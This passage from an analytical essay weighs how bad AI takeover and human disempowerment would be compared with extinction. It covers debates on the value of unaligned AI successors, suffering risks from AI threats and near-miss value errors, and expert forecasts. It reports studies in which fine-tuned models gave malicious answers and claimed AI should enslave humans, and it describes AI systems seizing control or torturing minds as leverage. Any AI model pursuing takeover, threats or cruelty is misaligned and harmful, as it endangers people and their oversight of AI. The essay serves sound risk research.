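2. After disempowerment, AI systems decide how to use nearly all of those resources.
3. What they do with them is worth little, because their goals have little connection to anything valuable.
4. Whatever the surviving humans keep is too small to make up the difference.
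5. Nobody can reverse the situation.

If all five premises are true, disempowerment loses almost as much value as extinction does. Greenblatt points out that sparing people would take less than a billionth of the resources AI systems could reach. But if value grows in proportion to resources, as the fourth premise assumes, people left with a billionth of the resources also keep only a billionth of the value. The fewer resources it takes to spare humanity, the less its survival adds by this measure.

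A more favourable case tests the argument better. Suppose AI systems take over without killing anyone. Everyone has a good home, excellent medicine and plenty of free time, and the systems reliably protect them from war and crime. People run their own households and towns, but neither they nor their descendants ever again have any say in where civilisation is going.

Someone who cares only about the welfare of people alive today might see no loss in this. Billions of them would be better off than they are now. Most people already have very little influence over where their country is heading, let alone the species, so they might hardly notice the change. On this view, the first premise is false, and comfortable disempowerment is far less bad than the death of 8.2 billion people.

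There are two ways to resist this conclusion without appealing to the distant future. The first is to doubt that the comfort would last. The example stipulates that the systems keep protecting people, but real survivors could not make them do so. Today citizens can vote out or overthrow a government, and even a dictator eventually dies. The second is to hold that freedom matters apart from comfort. On an account Bales takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, people are dominated whenever someone has the ability to control them illegitimately, even if that person never uses it. By that standard the survivors have lost something important even if the systems treat them well, though few people would consider the loss as bad as being killed.

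Kulveit and colleagues call even a future in which people live comfortably without control "an enormous loss of human potential", because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends of its own choosing. That is plainly true if choosing is valuable in itself, but if the value lies in what people would have chosen, the size of the loss depends on whether they would have chosen well.

For someone who accepts the first premise, the homes and the medicine barely affect the total, which depends almost entirely on the third premise. A funder who accepts both premises should treat disempowerment as almost as bad as extinction. A funder who rejects the first should count the comfortable case as almost no loss and focus on takeovers in which people die or live badly.

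### What AI systems might do with the future

An asteroid that killed everyone could leave a lifeless planet, whereas AI systems that killed everyone could go on to build a civilisation. AI systems that let people live could do so too. *The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point against people who treat a takeover as the waste of the entire future. The third premise, which is a claim about what AI systems would do, therefore applies whether or not people survive.

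Many people feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do, as parents are for their children. In *When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks it would be just as accurate to compare AI systems to corporations. One could imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit, with nobody inside it whose success is worth celebrating.

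He did not conclude that every unaligned AI would be worthless, and he described a deliberately implausible way to build one that might have value. Developers would simulate the Earth and rerun evolution until it produced an intelligent civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, then show its members the real world and give them control of it. These beings would not share human preferences in detail, but they would have a history, a social life and perhaps some decency. The developers could test for decency first by checking whether the civilisation would itself hand control to strangers it had simulated rather than risk extinction. Commenters objected that predicting how such beings would behave once they held real power might be as hard as aligning an AI.

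As the example illustrates, an AI can lack human preferences and still be a good successor, meaning one to which it would be reasonable to leave the universe. People often treat these two properties as one. Christiano thought that which AIs are good successors was possibly the most important question in moral philosophy, partly because people need an answer before they build such systems.

Matthew Barnett takes a more favourable view of unaligned AI in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. He starts from total utilitarianism, the theory that the best future is the one with the most wellbeing or satisfied preferences in total, no matter who has them. If AI systems have preferences that matter morally, satisfying them counts just as much as satisfying ours. On this theory, a human-run future is better only if it contains more wellbeing or satisfied preferences, and Barnett considers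 two reasons why it might.

He sees little support for the idea that aligned AI systems are more likely to be conscious than unaligned ones. Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm, so it may arise in any sufficiently complex mind. Developers would probably train both kinds of system on much the same human data, so there is no obvious reason why only one kind would have experiences. A system with an odd goal could also have a valuable life. Wanting a paperclip is no sillier than wanting a luxury watch, and a being could enjoy having either desire met.

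The other reason is that some humans want to fill the universe with happy beings, and AI systems that shared human preferences would help them. Barnett thinks this is a weak advantage because few people have that goal. Most would rather preserve wild habitats than use the land for data centres full of happy digital minds. He expects people in an aligned future to spend their wealth mainly on themselves and their families. An unaligned AI that picked up human moral concepts from its training could be more utilitarian than humans.

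Barnett concludes that alignment research is plausibly about neutral for a total utilitarian, since he sees no strong reason to expect a future with aligned AI to be better or worse than one with unaligned AI. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he also calls the preference for human values over AI values largely arbitrary from an impartial point of view. He still supports useful alignment work, because it would protect people who are alive now.

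Greenblatt disagreed with Barnett about where the future's value would come from. By utilitarian standards, he expects nearly all of it to come from people or AI systems that deliberately try to create it. Experiences that are by-products of ordinary economic activity would contribute very little, because someone who sets out to create good lives can get far more value from the same computing power.

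An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose resources spent on ordinary purposes yield 1 unit of value each, and resources spent deliberately on creating good lives yield 100. If humans devote 5% of resources to the deliberate kind, the average is

**0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 1 = 5.95**

Now suppose AI systems also devote 5% to what they consider good lives, but their idea of a good life is so different that it yields only a hundredth as much by our standards. Greenblatt thinks a gap of that size could easily arise even between two parties who both wanted to create good experiences. The average falls to

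**0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 1 = 1**

The AI-run future is then worth about a sixth as much as the human-run one, even though both civilisations are equally selfish. If neither devoted anything to creating good lives, both averages would be about 1, and Barnett would be right that the two futures are about equally valuable.

Greenblatt gives several reasons to expect the humans to do better. Selfishness lowers the value of both futures, so he compares only the altruistic part of each. He expects thoughtful humans to converge, after long reflection, on views fairly close to his own, and much less agreement from AI systems whose training has left them with messy, specific values. The altruists would not need to be a majority. If 90% of people mostly wanted status, they might compete for land on Earth or beautiful stars, and the other 10% could buy most of the computing power cheaply.

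Barnett answers that happiness counts equally whether someone creates it for selfish or altruistic reasons, so an AI system that gave itself an intensely good experience would add as much value as one that gave the same experience to another. There might also be far more AI systems than humans. Greenblatt doubted that today's training methods would produce systems that care about their own experiences. He thought such systems would more probably care about causing particular outcomes in the world. Christiano had written in a discussion of his own essay that if an AI fills the universe with objects that merely happen to be conscious, the result probably won't contain much value, because nobody is aiming for value.

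Another commenter defended human control with a simple model. In this model, there are a million possible sets of values, and you hold one of them. Humanity holds some of these sets, including yours, because you are human. An AI civilisation draws its values at random from the same million, so yours may well be missing. You would then expect humans to serve your values better, even if very few of them share your views. This conclusion depends on influence being spread evenly over the values in each group. It would also fail if training made AI systems especially likely to pick up the views in question, as Barnett suggests it might.

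Keeping humans in control also preserves their options. If people later decided that an AI civilisation would be better, they could create one and choose its values, but if they lost control, they could not take it back. Barnett objects that this is an advantage only if humans would choose well, and that each generation of humans is replaced by the next anyway. But the argument for keeping control requires only a moderate chance that people would choose well, and it is strongest for someone who is unsure which future is better.

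Barnett shows that we can't assume an AI-run future would be worthless. He does not show that it would be about as good as a human-run one, because the lack of a strong reason on either side isn't evidence that the two are equal. Greenblatt's point about deliberate effort seems to me stronger if total utilitarianism is right, but it relies on people reflecting carefully and then agreeing, which no society has tried on anything like the scale he has in mind. He also said that his reply was not a full case for human control.

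### The loss is a difference

The loss from a takeover also depends on how good a human-run future would have been. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) measures a future as a fraction of the best one humanity could feasibly reach. *Better Futures* treats extinction and a takeover by misaligned AI as futures of roughly zero value, and argues that a future under human control could fall far short of the best.

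A very good future may need many things to go right at once. Suppose its value is the product of five factors, such as how well people treat digital minds and how fairly they share resources. If humanity scores 80% on each factor, the future has 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the value of the best possible future.

Suppose the best reachable future is worth 100 and the expected human-run future is worth 30. All the numbers here are illustrative. The loss from a takeover is 30 minus the value of the AI-run future. The last column shows the value gained if research cuts the chance of a takeover by 1 percentage point.

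| Value of the AI-run future | Loss from a takeover | Gain from a 1-point cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 − 0 = 30 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 30 − 10 = 20 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 30 − 40 = −10 | −0.1 |

A value of 0 fits the view that the AI systems would have no experiences that matter, or that their satisfaction has no value unless they have goals we could endorse. It also requires that any surviving humans hold too small a share of the future to affect the total.

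A value of 10 fits someone who thinks AI minds can matter but expects an AI civilisation to produce much less value than ours. It also fits someone who is unsure, since a one-third chance that the AI-run future is as good as the human-run one and a two-thirds chance that it is worthless give an expected value of 10.

An AI-run future is worth 40 only if AI minds count as much as human ones, the AI systems use their resources better than people would, and the calculation gives no extra weight to the survival of humanity or to the wrong of taking power by force. On those assumptions, preventing a takeover makes the future worse, so the research has negative value. Barnett does not go that far. He thinks alignment is roughly neutral, which corresponds to an AI-run future worth about 30 and a loss of about zero.

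The deaths in a takeover make very little difference on this scale, because 8.2 billion lives are few compared with the number of people who could live later. Many people would take that as a reason to reject the scale, or at least to count those deaths separately.

A funder who can't decide between the three rows could average them. With a 50% weight on the first, 30% on the second and 20% on the third, the AI-run future is worth 0 + 3 + 8 = 11, and the loss is 19. The value of preventing a takeover is therefore lower, but still positive, with a one-in-five chance that the AI-run future would be better. Averaging assumes that a point represents the same amount of value under each moral view, which philosophers dispute.

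Changing the 30 matters just as much. If the human-run future were worth 60, the three losses would be 60, 50 and 20, and prevention would be worthwhile in every row. If it were worth 5, the losses would be 5, −5 and −35. *No Easy Eutopia*, the essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse in Forethought's series, makes the same connection, arguing that survival is worth more the more likely survivors are to reach a near-best future.

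A low score for the human-run future also strengthens the case for improving it. Suppose the human-run future is worth 30 points, the AI-run future is worth 0, and the chance of a takeover is 10%. Removing the risk adds 10% of 30, or 3 points. Raising the human-run future from 30 to 40 adds 10 points in the 90% of cases without a takeover, or 9 points. MacAskill (2025) argues on such grounds in *Introducing Better Futures* that improving the future deserves roughly as much priority as ensuring survival. He concedes that improving the future is probably less tractable. If it is a third as tractable, its advantage in this example disappears.

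Some of that work concerns AI systems themselves. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2024) argue that if people create AI systems that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to keep control of them without mistreating them. A human-run future with vast numbers of mistreated AI minds could be worth much less than 30.

A future worth a tiny fraction of the best possible one need not be bleak, as one of the series' contributors points out in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*. Our own world with all the harm and pain removed might score very low on this scale, because a much larger and better civilisation is possible. The comfortable survivors could also have excellent lives in a future that scores close to 0.

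The scale also needs to extend below zero. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that multiplying factors between zero and one can never produce a negative number, although people could easily create a future worse than nothing. AI systems could easily create one too. If the AI-run future were worth −50, the loss from a takeover would be 30 − (−50) = 80, compared with a loss of 30 from a future with nobody in it.

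## Outcomes worse than extinction

A future is worth less than nothing if the bad things in it outweigh the good. Researchers who study such futures mostly worry about suffering, because an advanced civilisation could contain enormous numbers of minds and might treat many of them terribly. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines a suffering risk, or s-risk, as one whose adverse outcome "would bring about severe suffering on an astronomical scale", vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far.

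Most of the severely ill hospital patients in one survey rated relying on a feeding tube, or being unable to get out of bed, as worse than death. If one life can be worse than death, a civilisation full of such lives could be worse than extinction.

### When an empty future would be better

Not every s-risk outcome is worse than extinction. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of those minds lived in agony, 10¹⁶ would be suffering, more than a million times the number of people alive today, but the rest might all have excellent lives. They therefore separate three kinds of outcome, which can overlap.

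| Kind of outcome | What happens | Worse than an empty future, if happiness and suffering count equally? |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomical suffering | At some point, a fraction of the population suffers more than everyone in Earth's history | Not necessarily |
| Net suffering | At some point, mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones | Not if enough happy lives come before or after |
| Pan-generational net suffering | Mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones over all of time | Yes, if the lives are about equally intense |

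The answers change if suffering counts for more than happiness. Suppose 99% of people have lives worth +1 each and 1% have lives of equally intense misery, which count as −*w*. The average is

**0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × *w***

With *w* = 1, the average is 0.98 and the future is very good. It falls below zero once *w* exceeds 99.

Several moral views give suffering extra weight. Prioritarians think helping someone matters more the worse off that person is. Others hold that making existing people happy matters more than creating new happy people, so creating a miserable life is a harm, but not creating a happy one is no loss. Some believe no amount of happiness can make up for torture. A view with roots in Buddhism and Epicureanism holds that happiness is simply the absence of suffering, so creating happy beings has no value in itself.

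The last two views make *w* effectively infinite. They therefore imply that a galaxy of joyful people, one of whom endured an hour of torture, would be worse than a lifeless one, and many people would reject them for that reason. Sotala and Gloor don't claim that everyone should accept these views, but they argue that almost any plausible set of values gives some reason to avoid s-risks, and that many would count some of these outcomes as at least as bad as extinction.

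### Suffering as a by-product

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) distinguishes suffering that is incidental to some other activity, suffering that an agent causes deliberately, and suffering from natural processes, such as the lives of wild animals. Factory farming is a present-day example of incidental suffering. Farmers don't want to hurt animals, but the cheapest way to produce meat hurts them. People slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food in 2012.

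An AI system could treat minds it builds in a similar way. Pain seems to have evolved because it is useful for guiding behaviour. Sotala and Gloor suggest that an AI with large projects might need huge numbers of worker robots or programs. If the working design that needed the fewest resources could feel pain, an AI indifferent to suffering would use it. On one psychological hypothesis, negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing, while positive ones lead people to explore and build up resources of their own. An AI that wanted to stay in control of its workers might therefore leave out positive emotions such as pleasure.

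An AI's research could also cause suffering. It might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, observe them and then delete them. It might also simulate the evolution of life on Earth, including all the animal suffering involved. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of simulated minds "mind crime".

None of this requires an AI hostile to humans. A system that faithfully served people but cared about nobody else could depend on workers who suffer. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (jonleighton and david-veldran, 2026) particularly emphasises AI systems aligned with values that don't prioritise preventing suffering.

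Nobody knows which kinds of computer program could suffer. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, it may be rare among worker programs, but if very simple algorithms can suffer, an indifferent AI could create vast amounts of it by accident. It is also unclear whether workers that suffer would be the most efficient. The philosopher David Pearce has suggested that different degrees of pleasure could be enough to motivate a mind. Ben West, whose argument Sotala and Gloor discuss, thinks that people are cruel mostly because cruelty is convenient, so they would give up factory farming if growing meat from cells became cheaper. An indifferent AI would likewise have no reason to build workers that feel pain if painless ones were more efficient.

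### Threats and conflict between AI systems

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on s-risks from AI, worries mainly about suffering that someone creates on purpose. An AI system in conflict with a rival that cares about suffering could create minds and threaten to torture them unless the rival gave in. If the rival refused, the AI might carry out the threat so that others would believe its next threat. The tactic works only against a target that cares about suffering, so an AI that cares could attract threats that an indifferent one would not.

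Carrying out a threat usually leaves both sides worse off, so capable bargainers should want to avoid it. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives an example of how they might fail. Two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, and each learns of the other's commitment too late. The two demands can't both be met. If each successor also has orders to carry out a threat unless it gets its full 60%, both threats could go ahead, even if both AI systems would have preferred an equal split.

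DiGiovanni expects that advanced AI systems will probably adopt bargaining methods that limit such damage, but he thinks early systems or their developers might make crude commitments that rule those methods out.

An AI could also want others to suffer for its own reasons. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* covers spite, sadism and an appetite for punishment, and how such traits emerge in language models. They can appear unexpectedly. The Center's *Research* page summarises experiments in which Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained models on the narrow task of writing insecure code. When asked unrelated questions, some of the models then claimed that AI should enslave humans, or gave malicious advice. In some cases, as many as 50% of responses were misaligned. In a later experiment, Anders Cairns Woodruff trained GPT-4.1 only on unpopular tastes in music and architecture,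 and an average of 15.9% of its answers were misaligned.

These results show that developers can produce hostile behaviour without meaning to. They are much weaker evidence for s-risks, because a model that gives a cruel answer may have no lasting goal of causing pain and no inclination to spend resources on it.

### Near misses

An AI that cared only about making paperclips would fill the universe with objects that cannot suffer, although its workers might suffer. An AI with almost the right values would fill the universe with minds, but could get something about them badly wrong. On his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik calls this possibility a near miss.

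In Tomasik's most extreme example, an AI is instructed to maximise *V*, a perfect representation of human values, but an error flips a sign and it maximises −*V* instead. It then creates the worst future it can by human standards, and the more accurately people have specified their values, the worse the result. Tomasik hopes this is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would prevent a stray particle from flipping the sign, and independent teams could check for human mistakes.

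He compares it with an email sent during Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. The campaign chairman, John Podesta, had received a message telling him to change his password, and an aide asked whether it was genuine. A colleague meant to reply that it was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into the account. The two missing letters made the reply disastrous, whereas a meaningless reply would have done no harm.

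In a milder near miss, an AI tries to fill the universe with happy creatures but misunderstands how happy minds work. The creatures might live with severe depression or anxiety. This would produce far less suffering per unit of resources than the sign-flip case, because the AI would not be trying to cause suffering.

Sotala and Gloor also describe how an AI that learned its values from the historical record might give too much weight to a bad one. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it might cause improper sexual dreams. An AI that learned to value propriety over relieving pain could impose that priority everywhere.

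### How a small chance can dominate the expected loss

An outcome that is a hundred times as bad as extinction and a hundredth as likely contributes as much expected loss as extinction does. The example below uses the earlier scale, on which the best reachable future is worth 100, the expected human-run future 30 and an empty future 0. Its probabilities are invented.

| Outcome | Value of the future | Loss | Probability | Expected loss |
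|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 30 | 10% | 3 |
| 100 times as bad | −2,970 | 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 |
| 1,000 times as bad | −29,970 | 30,000 | 0.1% | 30 |
| 100 times as bad, but far less likely | −2,970 | 3,000 | 0.001% | 0.03 |

In the third row, an outcome with a one-in-a-thousand chance accounts for ten times as much expected loss as extinction. If some research could make that outcome less likely, a funder who accepted those numbers would care far more about preventing it than about preventing extinction.

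However, the claim that an outcome could be a hundred times as great a loss as extinction needs justification. If the worst possible future is as bad as the best one is good, its value is −100 and the loss is 30 − (−100) = 130, only about 4.3 times the loss from extinction. That outcome would need a probability of about 2.3% to contribute as much expected loss as a 10% chance of extinction.

The loss from the worst future can be about a hundred times the loss from extinction under either of two assumptions. The first is that suffering counts about 30 times as heavily as happiness, which puts the worst future near −3,000. This also requires the human-run future to contain so little suffering that it is still worth 30. The second is that the human-run future is worth only 1, so extinction loses 1 and the worst future loses 101. The argument is therefore much stronger for people who give suffering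 extra weight, or who are pessimistic about what humans would do with the future, than for a classical utilitarian who expects things to go well.

### Objections and replies

Estimates of how likely these outcomes are rest on almost no evidence. In *Risk factors for s-risks*, Baumann (2019) calls individual scenarios highly speculative, and the Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that no specific path to catastrophe stands out as particularly likely. One reply is that many improbable scenarios could add up to a substantial risk. Baumann warns against judging the whole category by whichever example comes most easily to mind. Sotala and Gloor also cite historical precedents, noting that better ships made the transatlantic slave trade possible and industrial methods made factory farming possible.

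That history best supports the by-product route, because it shows that people will tolerate suffering on a huge scale when it is profitable. It has little to do with sign flips or threats between AI systems. Listing many scenarios doesn't establish their probabilities either. A funder who can't tell whether the probability is 0.1% or 0.001% can't tell whether the expected loss is 3 or 0.03, and any argument that combines tiny probabilities with huge stakes has this problem.

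Carl Shulman offers a reason to expect more happiness than suffering overall. If an advanced civilisation could turn energy into intense pleasure or intense suffering equally efficiently, and even slightly more people wanted to create pleasure than suffering, the pleasure could outweigh everything else. Sotala and Gloor answer that this fails if a single AI without compassion controls everything and prevents anyone from creating the pleasure. They also cite evidence that bad experiences affect people more strongly, and for longer, than good ones. That evidence comes from human brains, though, and designed minds need not work the same way. Shulman's argument is about the balance of happiness and suffering, so people who think happiness cannot make up for torture will find it less reassuring.

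Very few goals call for as much suffering as possible. Many people want a wonderful future for its own sake, while hardly anyone wants a terrible one, so the worst outcomes require things to go wrong in a very specific way. Threats, sadism and the desire to punish can make suffering the aim, but suffering that is a by-product of work would be only as intense as the work required. The most plausible s-risks are therefore probably much milder than the worst imaginable ones. An estimate of expected suffering will be far too high if it combines the likelihood of miserable worker programs with the severity of a sign flip.

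### Could partial progress on alignment make things worse?

If near misses are possible, safety research could increase the risk of them. Tomasik reasons that the chance of a near miss would be practically zero with no alignment research, because an AI's goals would be nowhere near human values, and zero with perfect research. The risk peaks somewhere in between, so more research raises it until progress passes that point, and nobody knows whether we have passed it yet.

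Suppose safety research cuts the chance of a takeover by an AI with alien goals from 50% to 40%, but raises the chance of a near miss, in which the AI's goals are almost right, from 0.1% to 0.2%. If a takeover loses 30 points of value and a near miss loses 3,000, the research prevents an expected loss of 3 points and adds an expected loss of 3, so it has no net benefit.

Before: 0.5 × 30 + 0.001 × 3,000 = 15 + 3 = 18

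After: 0.4 × 30 + 0.002 × 3,000 = 12 + 6 = 18

Raising the risk of a near miss by a tenth of a percentage point cancels out a cut of ten percentage points in the risk of takeover. But if a near miss loses only 130 points, the most it could lose if happiness and suffering count equally, the research reduces the expected loss from 15.13 to 12.26 and is clearly worthwhile.

The problem can look worse still to someone who cares only about reducing suffering. Tomasik supposes that the future will, by default, contain a millionth of the suffering it could. Teaching an AI to minimise suffering could then remove at most that millionth, while a sign flip that made the AI maximise suffering would create all the rest. On this calculation, teaching the AI this goal does more harm than good if the chance of a flip is above about one in a million. He calls the calculation simplistic, and thinks that wider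 concern for suffering helps in other ways, such as producing more researchers who work on the problem.

He doesn't conclude that people should stop doing alignment research. An AI that nearly shared human values might at least avoid causing the worst agony, while a paperclip-making AI would simulate people in unbearable pain if that were useful. He is unsure which poses the greater total risk of suffering, and recommends working on avoiding near misses rather than trying to change the overall amount of alignment research.

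Sotala and Gloor are more optimistic about alignment in general. Most people oppose enormous suffering, so an AI that shared human values should avoid causing it and could stop others from doing so. They also think it is much easier to give an AI goals that merely rule out terrible futures than to get every detail of human values right. If so, researchers could guard against the worst failures before solving the whole alignment problem.

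Holding back safety research might not keep AI systems far from human values. Companies want products that do what customers ask, so they would keep trying to align their systems, but fewer people would check for the errors that cause near misses.

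## What surveys and forecasts say about each level of harm

AI has never caused a global catastrophe, so researchers can't work out the probability of one from past cases and instead ask people for estimates. For extinction or something close to it, the typical answer ranges from under 1% to about 50%, partly because groups of respondents disagree about AI and partly because the surveys cover different events, with different deadlines and causes.

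### The expert panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) contains the most detailed recent forecasts. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Institute surveyed its standing panel of AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting geopolitical events.

The mildest event forecasters considered was an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. If one does happen, both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2031 and a 50% chance that it happens by 2035. Multiplying the experts' figures gives roughly a 15% chance by 2031 and 31% by 2035, although medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.

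This threshold is much easier to reach through deaths than through damage. An airliner crash caused by an AI error could kill more than 50 people, while $100 billion is a hundred times the damage threshold in California's SB 53. The forecast is therefore mostly about deaths, and it covers much more than misalignment. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks, followed by accidents and attacks involving military systems. So the experts' probability that a misaligned system will cause such an event is at most 62%, and probably much lower.

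The public's lower figure is consistent with widespread worry about AI, because people can worry about an event without thinking it will probably happen. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll of 2,051 American adults, most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use them to harm others.

The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed in late 2025 were much more pessimistic. They judged that, with business as usual, 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, on a scale where catastrophe begins at 1 million deaths or $100 billion of damage. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). One disaster could count under several risks, so the real figure may be far lower. Even so, the survey result is hard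 to reconcile with a 15% chance by 2031 of an event that requires only 50 deaths. The two are consistent if nearly all 18 risks refer to the same few disasters, or if many of the experts were thinking of outcomes such as authoritarian lock-in, which the scale also counts as catastrophic.

The Institute's panel forecast the risk of a global catastrophe separately for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. The panel used the usual threshold of 10% of people dying, but required the deaths to occur within five years.

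| AI-related global catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five over the longer periods and by more than twelve up to 2030. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that this is because governments and societies would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

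The median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if progress is rapid. The Institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each expert, and the median share was about two-thirds with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Experts who gave AI a high share argued that it would be involved in almost any future catastrophe. By that standard, a war that people start and fight with AI would count as an AI catastrophe, so the 10% may include a good deal of misuse.

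The panel also forecast harms other than deaths. With rapid progress, the median expert saw roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. The panel expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 with slow progress, or $70 billion with rapid progress.

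### From a threshold to expected deaths

A 10% chance that at least 10% of today's 8.2 billion people die means at least

**0.10 × 820 million = 82 million expected deaths**

The 2% forecast for slow progress gives a minimum of 16.4 million. The true figure could be much higher, because the forecast covers every death toll above the threshold. Each row below is consistent with the same 10% forecast.

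| When a catastrophe happens, it kills | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 10% of people every time | 82 million |
| 10% of people nine times in ten, otherwise everyone | 156 million |
| 10% of people half the time, otherwise everyone | 451 million |
| Everyone every time | 820 million |

To choose a row, a funder needs to know how often a disaster of this size would end in extinction. Greenblatt's estimate of about one in four applies only to AI takeovers, while the panel's forecast includes other disasters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues, much as RAND does, that even the collapse of civilisation does not imply extinction, because something further would have to kill the survivors. This is a reason to use the upper rows for wars and infrastructure failures. It matters less for a takeover, because AI systems could then kill the survivors themselves.

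Extinction estimates from a 2022 survey can't reliably show what share of the catastrophes in these forecasts would be extinctions, because they came from different people, four years earlier, and did not assume either rapid or slow progress. Karger and colleagues asked several groups for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the medians: 0.38% for 88 superforecasters, 3% for AI experts and 4.75% for 15 specialists in existential risk. Dividing the AI experts' 3% by the 10% forecast for rapid progress suggests that three in ten catastrophes would be extinctions, but dividing it by the 2% forecast for slow progress gives an impossible 150%.

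A funder also has to decide how likely rapid progress is. The average expert on the panel expected 23% of the panel to say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario matched events most closely. This is easy to misread as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could have given almost the same answer if they expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid anyway. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report to explain what the figure meant after criticism from readers, discussed under its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

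If *w* is the probability of rapid progress, and every other case is as safe as the slow scenario, the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is

**2% + 8% × *w***

This comes to 3.8% with *w* at 23%, and 6% with *w* at 50%. Recent evidence favours a higher *w* than forecasters would have chosen a year or two ago. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters had underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while the leaders of AI companies had expected slightly too much. In November 2026 METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, concluded from test scores that development at Anthropic was already very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. However, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic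 redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance.

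AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, the median answer to the same question rose to 10%. When three versions of the question were pooled, 51% of researchers gave an answer of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The survey went to 19,874 addresses, and the analysis used 1,580 responses.

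Opinion moved much less than the median's rise from 5% to 10% suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% until just over half of them say 10% or more. When the three versions of the 2023 question are pooled in the same way, about 47% of researchers gave at least 10%, so a shift of about four percentage points was enough to move the median to 10%. The average answer to the main question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

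The average is the more relevant figure for a funder who trusts every respondent equally, because it gives each estimate the same weight. The median ignores how high the highest estimates are, and using it (10%) instead of the average (18.3%) cuts the expected loss almost in half. But a funder who thinks the highest estimates come from people who haven't thought carefully has a reason to prefer the median.

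Neither number describes a view the researchers share. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter of them gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. He argues that outsiders can usually trust experts who agree with each other, but that these experts don't agree on anything.

Researchers were more concerned about other problems than about misaligned AI. In the 2024 round, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals and 43% of powerful AI causing a catastrophe. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% of whom named existential risk as their main concern. These answers are compatible with a 10% estimate, since a person can think a disaster has a one-in-ten chance and still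 worry more about something that is already happening. In the AI Impacts survey, 72% wanted more research on AI safety.

### Groups selected for concern

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

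These people had chosen to work on existential risk, and most people who think the risk is negligible choose other work. The organisers also decided whom to invite, and one critic complained that they favoured people who already shared a particular set of ideas. The question did not mention AI, so the 25% includes nuclear war, engineered pandemics and any other cause. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% and expected most of the risk to be disempowerment, which might not make the future bad.

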